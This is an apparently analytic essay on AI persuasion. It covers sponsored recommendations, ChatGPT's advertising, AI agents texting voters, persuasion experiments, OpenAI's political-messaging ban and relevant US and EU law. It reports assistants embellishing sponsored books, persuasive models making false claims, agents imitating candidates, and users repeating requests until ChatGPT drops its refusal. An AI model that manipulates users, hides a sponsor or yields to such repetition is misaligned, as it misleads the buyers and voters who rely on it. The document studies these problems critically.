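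An agent can have no stake and still manipulate, so its instructions are a better guide to whether it does. The e-book assistants were told to use whatever persuasive strategies were effective, so giving readers reasons was just one more tactic that might work. A deployer could instead tell an agent to reject any pitch that doesn't give the reader a real reason, and to choose the most persuasive of the rest. Barristers work under a roughly similar limit, because they can't use inadmissible evidence however persuasive it is. An agent with these instructions doesn't seem manipulative under Klenk's definition, because it doesn't disregard reasons.

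That instruction would still allow the assistant to be one-sided. If a reader says she loves polar stories, telling her that a sponsored thriller is set in the Arctic gives her a real reason to choose it. But she could miss a better Arctic thriller that the assistant described in half a sentence.

### Objections to Klenk's account

The politician's voters hear the same speech a sincere candidate could have given. It is hard to see what complaint they have about it, though they have good reason to distrust her next one. The indifference Klenk describes may therefore be better understood as a problem with a persuader's reliability than as a flaw in everything it says.

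The definition also seems too broad. Klenk criticises a rival theory using the example of dressing up for a job interview, which doesn't look like manipulation. But a candidate who wears a suit purely because it impresses interviewers seems to meet both of Klenk's own conditions. Klenk accepts that parents who steer small children without explaining themselves also meet them, and adds that manipulation is often permissible. Klenk also concedes that the account might classify every generative AI system as manipulative, which would make it useless for telling good uses from bad ones.

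If manipulation is often permissible, showing that a shopping assistant manipulates people doesn't show that it wrongs them. I think the manipulation in the bookshop was wrong because the reader had asked the assistant for help and was relying on it to tell her which books suited her, whereas nobody relies on a candidate's suit in that way.

### Bullshit and attempts to measure it

Harry Frankfurt described a related kind of indifference in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay republished as a book in 2005. He argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, only whether it serves their purpose. He thought advertising was full of classic examples. Klenk treats bullshit as one kind of manipulation, since someone who doesn't care about truth can hardly care about revealing good reasons.

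The e-book assistants did some of this. They were 43 percentage points more likely to embellish a sponsored book than an unsponsored one, for example with plausible claims about its reception that nothing in the catalogue supported. Claims that the catalogue contradicted were rare, and only three points more common for sponsored books. But the tactics most closely linked to success were caveats and flat descriptions, which can be true. A fact-checker could approve every sentence and miss most of what the assistant was doing, so Klenk's broader account is more useful here than Frankfurt's.

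*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applies Frankfurt's idea to language models. It argues that developers build these models to produce plausible text, so the models have no concern for truth even when they are right. The paper distinguishes "soft" bullshit, which is indifferent to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also misleads people about the speaker's agenda. An assistant that embellishes a book's merits while hiding its sponsor seems to produce the hard kind.

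*Machine Bullshit* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" that compares how likely a model considers statements to be true with whether it asserts them. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. An honest model asserts what it thinks is true, so *r* is near 1 and the index is near 0. A consistent liar asserts what it thinks is false, so *r* is near −1, but the index is still near 0 because what it asserts still depends on what it thinks is true. If an assistant says that whichever book is sponsored suits the reader best, regardless of what it believes, *r* is near 0 and the index is near 1. Liang and colleagues found that training models on people's ratings of their answers, a standard way to make chatbots helpful, made the problem worse.

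The index assumes that the probabilities a model gives are its beliefs, which is debatable. It also can't detect an assistant that says only true things about the books but says far more about one than the others.

G. A. Cohen, whose kidnapper example showed that some arguments depend on who makes them, objected to Frankfurt's theory of bullshit. *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002) argues that an academic can sincerely believe a sentence too obscure for anyone to make sense of. That sentence is bullshit even though its writer cares about the truth, so bullshit can be a defect in what someone says rather than in their attitude to it. We can therefore criticise a machine's empty product description without first settling whether the model cares about anything.

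### Working for the buyer and the seller

A customer in a bookshop knows that the assistant works for the shop. She may enjoy a recommendation and still keep in mind that the assistant is there to sell books. An AI assistant that she also uses to plan her week and check her letters appears to work for her, so she has less reason to be wary of its recommendations. If sellers pay for it to steer her, it is working for them as well as for her.

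The law has long treated an open seller differently from an adviser who is also paid by someone else. In a case decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2014, a company called Cedar had negotiated the purchase of the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for the buyers, and the seller had agreed to pay Cedar €10 million without the buyers' informed consent. The court held that the money belonged to the buyers. Under this rule, an adviser has to give up a secret commission even if the client lost nothing, because the client was entitled to undivided loyalty.

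The same court ruled differently in 2025 on car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed customers no duty of loyalty, because a dealer selling a car is plainly pursuing its own interests. One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won on the separate ground that the credit arrangement was unfair to him. The commission was 55% of the total charge for credit, and the paperwork had hidden the dealer's commercial tie to the lender.

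An assistant on a bookseller's own website is more like the car dealer, and a general-purpose assistant is more like Cedar. The comparison is moral, as courts haven't settled whether the company behind a chatbot owes its users loyalty. But a company that advertises its assistant as being on the user's side invites users to rely on it in a way that makes a secret commission wrong, even if the assistant has no stake in the outcome. Cedar would have been disloyal even if it had given the €10 million to charity, because the buyers would still have been taking advice from someone bound to the seller.

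Divided loyalty can also cost users money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which an operator gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* then tested four short requests that users could add to protect themselves. The most effective was to ask for the options in a table, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero on two OpenAI models. This presumably works because an option with its own row and price is harder to neglect, but users will only think to ask for a table if they suspect a problem.

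Some people might happily accept sponsored advice in return for a free assistant, as newspaper readers accept adverts. But they can only agree to this if they know that companies can pay to influence the advice itself, not just to place adverts next to it.

### How chatbots carry advertising now

The largest chatbot companies say they don't sell their answers. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts are labelled and visually separate, and that they "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and cannot read conversations. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

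ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly, earning at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August and reaching 89 countries by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). One language model interprets the conversation and nominates adverts, while a separate system writes the reply. Osmundson (2026) adds in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the advertising system uses several turns of the conversation and then runs an auction.

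The auction depends on relevance as well as price, and advertisers can pay per view or per click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Suppose a user asks about a seaside holiday. A hotel bids $2 a click and scores 0.9 for relevance, while a car-hire firm bids $3 and scores 0.5. In a typical auction of this kind, the hotel wins because its bid times its relevance score is higher (2 × 0.9 = 1.8, against 3 × 0.5 = 1.5). It pays just enough to beat the other bid, about $1.67 a click (1.5 ÷ 0.9). OpenAI's exact formula may differ.

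When advertisers pay per click, the operator earns a success fee for getting attention, like the one Urban Legend's influencers seem to have had. OpenAI would earn more if ChatGPT's answers made people want the product advertised below them. Keeping the two systems apart stops an advertiser's bid from reaching the model that writes the answer. But a developer could still later train that model on which answers led to clicks, so the promise about answers is also needed.

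Other companies differ in how much advertising and selling they allow in their AI products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that Google can show adverts above, below and, in some countries, within its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Perplexity, an AI search company, lets users buy products through its service. Anthropic says Claude will carry no adverts, advertisers won't influence its responses, and it won't include product placements users haven't asked for.

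The e-book experiment offers some support for keeping adverts out of the answer. Putting a sponsored book first without praising it raised the selection rate to only 26.8%, compared with 61.2% when the model argued for the book. OpenAI's design, which puts a labelled advert outside the reply, should steer people less than an assistant that promotes the product in its reply.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) looks for ways to fit adverts into a model's replies coherently and without delay. It also quotes a 2015 US Federal Trade Commission policy that treats promotional messages as deceptive if they mislead consumers into thinking they are "independent, impartial, or not from the sponsoring advertiser itself". Labelling the adverts might satisfy that policy, but the e-book readers' choices suggest that a label would do much less to protect them.

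Some of OpenAI's advertising rules have already changed. In February it said that adverts wouldn't appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules four times since March. Accounts also differ on whether past chats affect which adverts users see. OpenAI said in February that it matched adverts to past chats as well as the current topic, but *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in late August that it used only the current conversation. OpenAI hasn't changed its promise that adverts don't influence answers, and says it never will.

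Users can't easily check that promise. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that without access to the training data and methods, users can't tell whether a company has subtly biased its answers towards a product. Outsiders could compare the answers on free accounts with those on ad-free ones, but the two may run on different models. An auditor with the company's cooperation could run a better test, based on the e-book design. For a few weeks, the company would choose at random which of several similar products to advertise, and the auditor would count how often ChatGPT's own answers recommended each one. If the answers are independent of the advertising, they should recommend the advertised products no more often than the others.

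## AI agents texting voters in the 2026 US midterms

OpenAI shows product adverts alongside ChatGPT's answers, but it accepted no political ones during the 2026 elections. It also forbids campaigns from using its models to message voters at scale. Several start-ups sell such messaging as a service, and a growing number of campaigns had AI agents text voters before the November midterms.

One of those campaigns belonged to Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026) reports that Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support. He called letting AI chatbots text voters probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but he did it because he wanted people to feel listened to.

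CBS News reports that campaigns give the agents approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. The companies that sell the agents talk more about listening to voters than persuading them. But campaigns also use what voters say to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026). For example, a voter who says she is worried about hospital closures gives the campaign an argument to use in its next message to her.

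Voters may not know they are texting a machine. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Some companies train their agents to sound like the candidate. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in their first message, and New Jersey was considering its own disclosure rule.

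Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters. He said a disclaimer would make it a lot better but would defeat the original purpose of campaign texting. Justice sells a competing product, but if he is right, campaigns are paying partly for voters to believe they are texting with a person. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who gets up to five political texts a day, complained instead that "you really can't tell who they're coming from." A notice that said only "this is an AI" wouldn't tell her who sent the text.

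AI agents may soon phone voters too. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative described persuasive calls by AI agents as a coming step.

### A volunteer, a paid canvasser and an agent

Tom Carroll, the chief executive of the texting company Convos, describes its AI agent as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". The agent answers within 30 seconds, in any language. But human volunteers work unpaid because they want the candidate to win, a motive the agent doesn't have.

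| | Volunteer | Paid canvasser | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Usually strong, since she gives up her evenings | Possible, but she may just need the wages | None; only the sponsor can have it |
| Who answers for a false claim | She does, among people who may know her, and so does the campaign | She can lose her job, and the campaign can lose votes | The campaign, the deployer or the developer |
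| Refusing a message | She can stop at no cost to herself | She can stop, but may lose her pay | It refuses only what its training or instructions rule out |

The agent is in one respect easier to hold to account than the other two, because a deployer can store every text it sends, while a conversation on a doorstep usually leaves no record. If the campaign had to hand over the texts, a rival or a regulator could check whether the agent had lied. But campaigns often don't want to admit that they use these agents. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, says that clients want to protect their "secret sauce" and don't know how the public will react.

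A more troubling difference is that an agent may be less able than a volunteer to refuse to send a false message. Suppose a campaign wants to tell voters, falsely, that its opponent plans to close the local hospital. A volunteer who knows better can refuse to send the message and might also tell a reporter. An agent given the claim as "campaign-approved material" may have no way of knowing that it is false. A mischievous voter may also find it easier to get an agent than a volunteer to say things the campaign would never have approved. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressive groups, warns that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", possibly in the candidate's voice.

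### What one conversation does to a voter's choice

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on using AI to persuade voters about candidates. The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and asked them to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two. The researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views.

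A model that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of campaign adverts, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. People who talked to a model that supported their own candidate barely moved.

The researchers ran similar experiments around national elections with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and found larger effects. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came among 500 Massachusetts residents who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters have usually heard far less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, and can't follow a party label, so the tram agent may persuade voters more easily than an agent that works for a well-known politician.

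Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but voters who get a text may not know this. The experiment could therefore underestimate the effect of a concealed agent. It could also overestimate the effect, because the participants had agreed to have a conversation.

Models that argued for right-leaning politicians also made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, according to The Spokesman-Review. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. A deployer that charged both parties the same price might therefore be selling one of them a less reliable agent. That party might not mind if the agent still won votes, but the voters who heard from it would be worse informed.

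### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried to find out what a sponsor would have to change to make a model more persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used AI to check 466,769 factual claims the models made in the conversations, and compared the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

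GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to persuade | +2.29 points | In the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
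| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.32 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training open models to copy successful conversations | No clear effect | 4.9 points more accurate claims |

The method in the second row comes closest to what a company selling persuasion might do. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor chose one. Choosing replies this way resembles a success fee, as does El and Zou's training on winning pitches.

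Models that knew a participant's initial views, and in some cases her age, gender and politics, were only 0.43 points more persuasive on average than models that didn't. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling models to use either of two techniques that human campaigners favour, appealing to the listener's moral values and encouraging her to talk about her own experience, worked less well than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

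More persuasive models were often less accurate, but the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When one model was told to make information up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that tries to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. If so, a deployer that checked for false claims could remove them without losing many votes.

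Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that if a sponsor combined the most effective choices, the agent would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average agent they tested. It would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average agent made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

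### From conversations to votes

A voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Most experiments skip the first step by paying people to talk to a chatbot, but *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes both steps when it compares the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning.

Campaigns depend on people choosing to reply. Santalucia told NPR that about 5–10% of people respond to Vector Political's texts, and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million people could expect 5,000 to 20,000 long conversations. Figures from a Wisconsin judicial election earlier in 2026 fit this estimate. A political committee aligned with the Democrats hired Convos to text more than a million voters and had just over 10,000 conversations in less than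 three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. The committee's candidate, Chris Taylor, won easily, so the texts are unlikely to have decided the race.

If each of those 10,000 conversations had a 2% chance of winning a vote, the campaign would gain 200 votes. At 21%, the shift Velez and colleagues found after a single open conversation about basic income, it would gain 2,100. The lower figure is probably more realistic for a well-known candidate, and the higher one for a measure few voters have thought about. Even 200 may be too high, because some people who reply already support the candidate and others just want to complain.

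Volunteers who texted the same million people would also struggle to get replies. The agent's main advantage is that the campaign doesn't need people to answer the replies it gets. At ten minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take volunteers almost 1,700 hours.

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues also found that people whose everyday assistant had secretly argued about basic income rated the assistant as more biased than other users did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That is a deterrent for a developer that wants to keep its customers, but it may not apply to a campaign that texts strangers, which has no subscribers to lose even though it might annoy people.

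### What OpenAI allows and forbids

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans "scaled campaign messaging" that argues for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure. The ban applies even to people who don't work for a campaign. OpenAI also forbids lobbying. The tram agent would break these rules whichever side hired it.

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Helping a person draft or edit a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver | Creating or automatically sending campaign emails, texts, direct messages or robocalls |
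| Brainstorming slogans or themes that someone will deliver | Writing messages for particular individuals or groups, even if a person reviews them before they go out |
| Analysing data for budgets, policy or trends | Deciding which voter or donor should get which message |
| Internal memos, planning, research summaries and administrative work | Public campaign chatbots or agents that interact with voters, donors or the media |
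| Making material more accessible | Fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters or comments |

A lot depends on who delivers the words. ChatGPT can help write a speech for 20,000 people in a stadium if the candidate gives it, but it can't write one email for retired nurses and another for farmers, even if a staff member checks both.

OpenAI doesn't explain why delivery matters so much, but there are good reasons for the distinction. Rivals and reporters can hear a speech and answer it, and a candidate who promises different things to different audiences may be caught. A person who has to say the words can also refuse. Human review offers much weaker protection. An employee who spent ten seconds on each text would need about 28 hours to check 10,000, and would probably stop few of them. Personal information had only a small effect in the British experiments, which suggests that the better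 reason to ban targeted messages is that nobody outside the campaign sees what each group is told, rather than that the messages are more persuasive.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has separate rules against manipulation. One of the "red-line" principles in the October 2025 version is that OpenAI won't allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation or let its models be used to erode participation in civic life. A more specific section bars the models from helping with targeted manipulation of people's political views, but lets them discuss politics and write political material for a general audience. The campaign ban is much broader because it also covers texts that are true, fair and open about their sponsor.

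OpenAI therefore needs a different justification for the ban, and the one it gives is that the public, civil society and governments should have "more time to adapt to AI". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the ban continues while these groups and the campaigns develop norms for AI in politics. OpenAI gave a different reason in an earlier statement, quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, which said the company was still studying how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion and would keep the ban "until we know more". Researchers have since learned a great deal about this, partly by testing OpenAI's models, and the company has kept the ban.

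OpenAI's request for time to adapt is reasonable when few states require even a basic notice. But it hasn't said what would count as having adapted, so a temporary measure could easily become permanent. People may also need some experience with AI persuaders to learn how to deal with them. In the quiz experiment with Claude, people who had resisted one of its false claims became harder for it to persuade afterwards. A ban that kept every agent away from voters would prevent them from getting this practice, though other companies' agents were already providing it in 2026.

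### Uneven enforcement

OpenAI has acted most visibly against products whose makers publicised them. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that in 2023 OpenAI objected to how FiscalNote, a Washington company, described using ChatGPT with VoterVoice. That service sends officials huge numbers of targeted messages for interest groups. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the start-up behind Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, had paid for the bot.

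It is much harder to stop a campaign worker from typing a request into ChatGPT. In 2023 the *Washington Post* asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump, and it wrote one immediately, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*.

The *Post* tried again in 2026, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes its findings at length. In late July and early August, the newspaper asked for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. ChatGPT wrote several, but about a month later it refused the same request and said it couldn't target political messages at a group such as mothers. Its refusals weren't consistent, however. It wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, then refused the identical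 request later that day.

The *Post* also searched campaign finance records and found that 39 congressional candidates and around 30 parties and political committees had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. A subscription doesn't break any rule, because campaigns can use ChatGPT for memos and planning, but two candidates stated in their filings that they had used it for advertising. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. That is a small sum for a national party, but at about a cent per letter it would pay for more than 800,000 letters, so spending is a poor guide to how much a campaign has produced.

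Political consultants told the *Post* that the records understate the practice, since voters are less likely to trust a message if they know AI wrote it. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI set up a "war room" shortly before the vote to catch uses that broke its terms.

### Whether the ban rewards campaigns that ignore it

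Wilson complained to the *Post* that OpenAI's rules can seem arbitrary. For example, ChatGPT is allowed to help a campaign develop its early-childhood education plans, but not to write a social media post promoting them. The distinction between public and private messages doesn't resolve his complaint, because anyone can read a post.

A more serious objection is that the ban puts honest campaigns at a disadvantage. They have to write their own messages, while a less scrupulous rival can repeat a request until ChatGPT fulfils it. The rival can also leave the work to an outside group, as campaigns already do with negative adverts, and consultants expect more campaigns to do this with AI material.

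A rival can also avoid OpenAI altogether. The super PAC behind Dean.Bot planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. Open models have become far better since then, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a sponsor doesn't need a large one. Letting a predictor choose the replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a very small model, from about six points to about nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer can't withdraw an open model from a campaign that has already downloaded it.

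These facts show that the ban is sometimes evaded, but so are most campaign rules, and people usually respond by asking for better enforcement. The size of the disadvantage to campaigns that obey the ban also matters. If texting a million people wins 200 votes, a campaign loses little by obeying. If it wins many thousands, the campaign has a real grievance, but the public also has more reason to want limits on the agents. The objection is therefore strongest when the case for restricting AI persuasion is also strongest, and it supports a rule that binds every developer at least as well as it supports dropping OpenAI's ban.

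### The voter's interest in hearing arguments

Another objection to the ban is that it ignores what voters might gain. If a voter wants to know whether the tram will stop near the hospital, a true answer is as useful to her from an agent as from a volunteer. In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), the American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn based a theory of free speech on this kind of interest among listeners. He used the example of a town meeting, which protects speech for the sake of the people who have to vote at the end. He thought it mattered less that everyone spoke than that "everything worth saying shall be said". On this view, voters' need for arguments is reason enough to let them hear the agent, even if it has no stake in the tram and no right to speak.

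The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had made it a crime for companies to spend money to influence a ballot measure unless they had a stake in it, meaning that it materially affected their business. Several companies wanted to oppose a measure on personal income tax, and the Court struck the law down 5–4. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the capacity of speech to inform the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". The ruling restrains governments and doesn't oblige OpenAI to serve anyone, but its reasoning is a direct argument against excluding the tram agent on the grounds that it has nothing to gain.

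Meiklejohn himself identified one limit of this argument. He thought that if twenty people at the meeting share a view and one of them has read out their case, the moderator shouldn't let the others read it out again. Voters need to hear each good argument, but not from every person or machine that a sponsor can afford. So their interest in hearing arguments gives little support to mass messages that repeat the same case.

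It gives more support to conversations, because a reply to a voter's own question isn't a repetition. Carroll told KSL that Convos is "just as much a tool for the voter", since anyone who receives a text can reply at any time during the campaign and ask about it. This is a good defence of an agent that answers questions, but a weaker one of an agent that uses the answers to steer the voter towards whatever argument is most likely to work on her.

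Voters also need the answers to be true. An agent that makes six or seven false claims in a conversation may leave a voter worse informed than if she had heard nothing, particularly if the other side never reaches her. Voters' interests therefore favour agents built to inform, and do not entitle sponsors to use the most persuasive agent available.

OpenAI could reply that voters can already ask ChatGPT, which it designs to be objective by default and not to hide relevant viewpoints. A neutral assistant may well be the better source on where the tram will stop. But people seldom ask assistants about elections. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A voter may also want to hear a campaign's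 own case and challenge its weak points, which a neutral summary doesn't let her do.

OpenAI's ban is therefore hardest to defend where it covers a clearly labelled chatbot on a campaign's own website. Voters choose to visit, know whose chatbot it is and ask their own questions. Journalists and rivals can also question it and publish any false answers. None of this is true of an agent that texts strangers in the candidate's voice, which OpenAI also forbids.

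## Six jobs a deployer might be offered

A deployer that doesn't build on OpenAI's models may have to write its own rules on political work. Suppose a company rents out persuasive agents in California and the European Union, and receives six requests in one week:

1. A manufacturer wants a draft of its reply to a government consultation, which its director will sign.
2. A furniture shop wants an agent to sell its own goods in the chat window on its website.
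3. A comparison site wants an agent to advise people on loans, while the site takes commission from lenders.
4. A candidate for mayor wants an agent to text voters in her name.
5. A landowner wants an agent to post online as dozens of local residents who oppose a housing plan.
6. Both sides of a tram referendum want to hire an agent.

### The legal minimum in December 2026

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bans misleading people online about whether they are dealing with a bot, but only if whoever uses the bot also means to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. Anyone who discloses the bot isn't liable under the section. An agent that posed as a human volunteer and said only true things about the candidate might not break this law. The landowner's fake residents seem to fall outside it,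 since a council's decision on housing isn't an election.

The law may not reach the candidate's texts either. It defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, according to the text the California Legislature reprinted in a later bill, and an ordinary text message doesn't obviously fit. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that a bot is an account whose posts are all or almost all "not the result of a person", but in many campaigns a person sends the first text. NPR reported that California makes campaigns disclose a virtual assistant in their first message, which is stricter than what the bot law clearly requires. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended the law, stalled in committee that August.

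California's older rule for automated phone calls is tougher than the bot law, which doesn't require a bot to name anyone. Before a recorded message plays, a live person must name the organisation behind the call and ask whether the listener agrees to hear the message, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

American rules on paid endorsements matter most to the loan adviser. Under the Federal Trade Commission's guides, endorsers should disclose any tie to a seller that their audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much weight it gives the endorsement. Since 2023 the guides have also covered endorsers that only appear to be people or institutions. A 2024 rule bans fake customer reviews, so the furniture shop's agent can't pose as a happy customer. These rules cover only goods and services, so they don't stop the same agent from posing as an unhappy neighbour of a building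 site.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) requires much more. It covers paid messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, or a legislative or regulatory process, including local ones. Each advert must carry a label that names the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls it. In the three months before a vote, the deployer may work only for sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote in it, or EU companies that no one from outside the EU controls. Online adverts can use personal data to target a voter only if she supplied the data herself and explicitly agreed to this use.

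Rauchfleisch and Jungherr read these rules as excluding chatbots. But the definition covers messages sent "by any means", so it seems to include a paid agent that texts voters for a candidate. Read literally, the definition might even include the manufacturer's reply to the consultation, though that would be odd because the officials reading the reply already know who signed it.

Whether the regulation covers the posts about housing depends on what the council is deciding. The preamble describes a regulatory process as one that produces binding decisions of general application, which fits a zoning plan better than a permit for one building. The regulation also exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and the landowner's agent would be faking such opinions.

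The EU's AI Act adds a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on the "provider", meaning the company that offers the system under its own name. In these six jobs, that company is the one this report calls the deployer. The act's own term "deployer" better fits a client who decides how to use the agent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". An honest disclosure by the loan adviser would have to mention the lenders. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court might decide that the act requires only the AI notice.

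The act also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform people about public matters, unless a person has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility. The manufacturer's director can meet both conditions by checking and signing the reply, though a spell-check wouldn't count. The landowner could avoid the label only if someone publicly took responsibility for the posts, which would expose the scheme.

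Finally, the act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. A loan adviser that steered indebted users to the lender with the highest commission could come close to this, but steering a shopper to the wrong sofa would hardly cause significant harm.

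An agent's lack of motive is no defence under this ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says a harmful effect is enough, even if nobody intended it. DLA Piper (2025) adds that the guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but explains the system's aims.

| Job | Main duties in California | Main duties in the EU |
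|---|---|---|
| Consultation reply | No AI notice | No AI label if the director checks and signs it |
| Furniture shop | Don't pose as a human to deceive buyers, or invent customers | Say that it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Loan adviser | Disclose the commission | Say that it is an AI, and don't exploit people in financial trouble |
| Candidate's texts | Unclear whether the bot law covers texts | Say that it is an AI, name the sponsor and keep records |
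| Fake residents | Probably none under the bot law if the names are invented | Unlawful in practice, because the posts would need an AI label or a responsible editor |
| Tram referendum | As for the candidate's texts | As for the candidate's texts, for both sponsors |

### Who answers for what the agent says

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Software can't agree to anything or pay damages, so an AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) therefore uses the law of agency as a list of harms to prevent rather than applying it to software directly. In most of these jobs, the client would be the principal, the deployer would be the client's agent, and the AI would be the deployer's tool.

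The client will often have to answer to outsiders for what the tool says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after its chatbot offered a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The furniture shop could face a similar claim if its agent promised a refund that the shop doesn't give. California has since barred developers and users of AI from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025).

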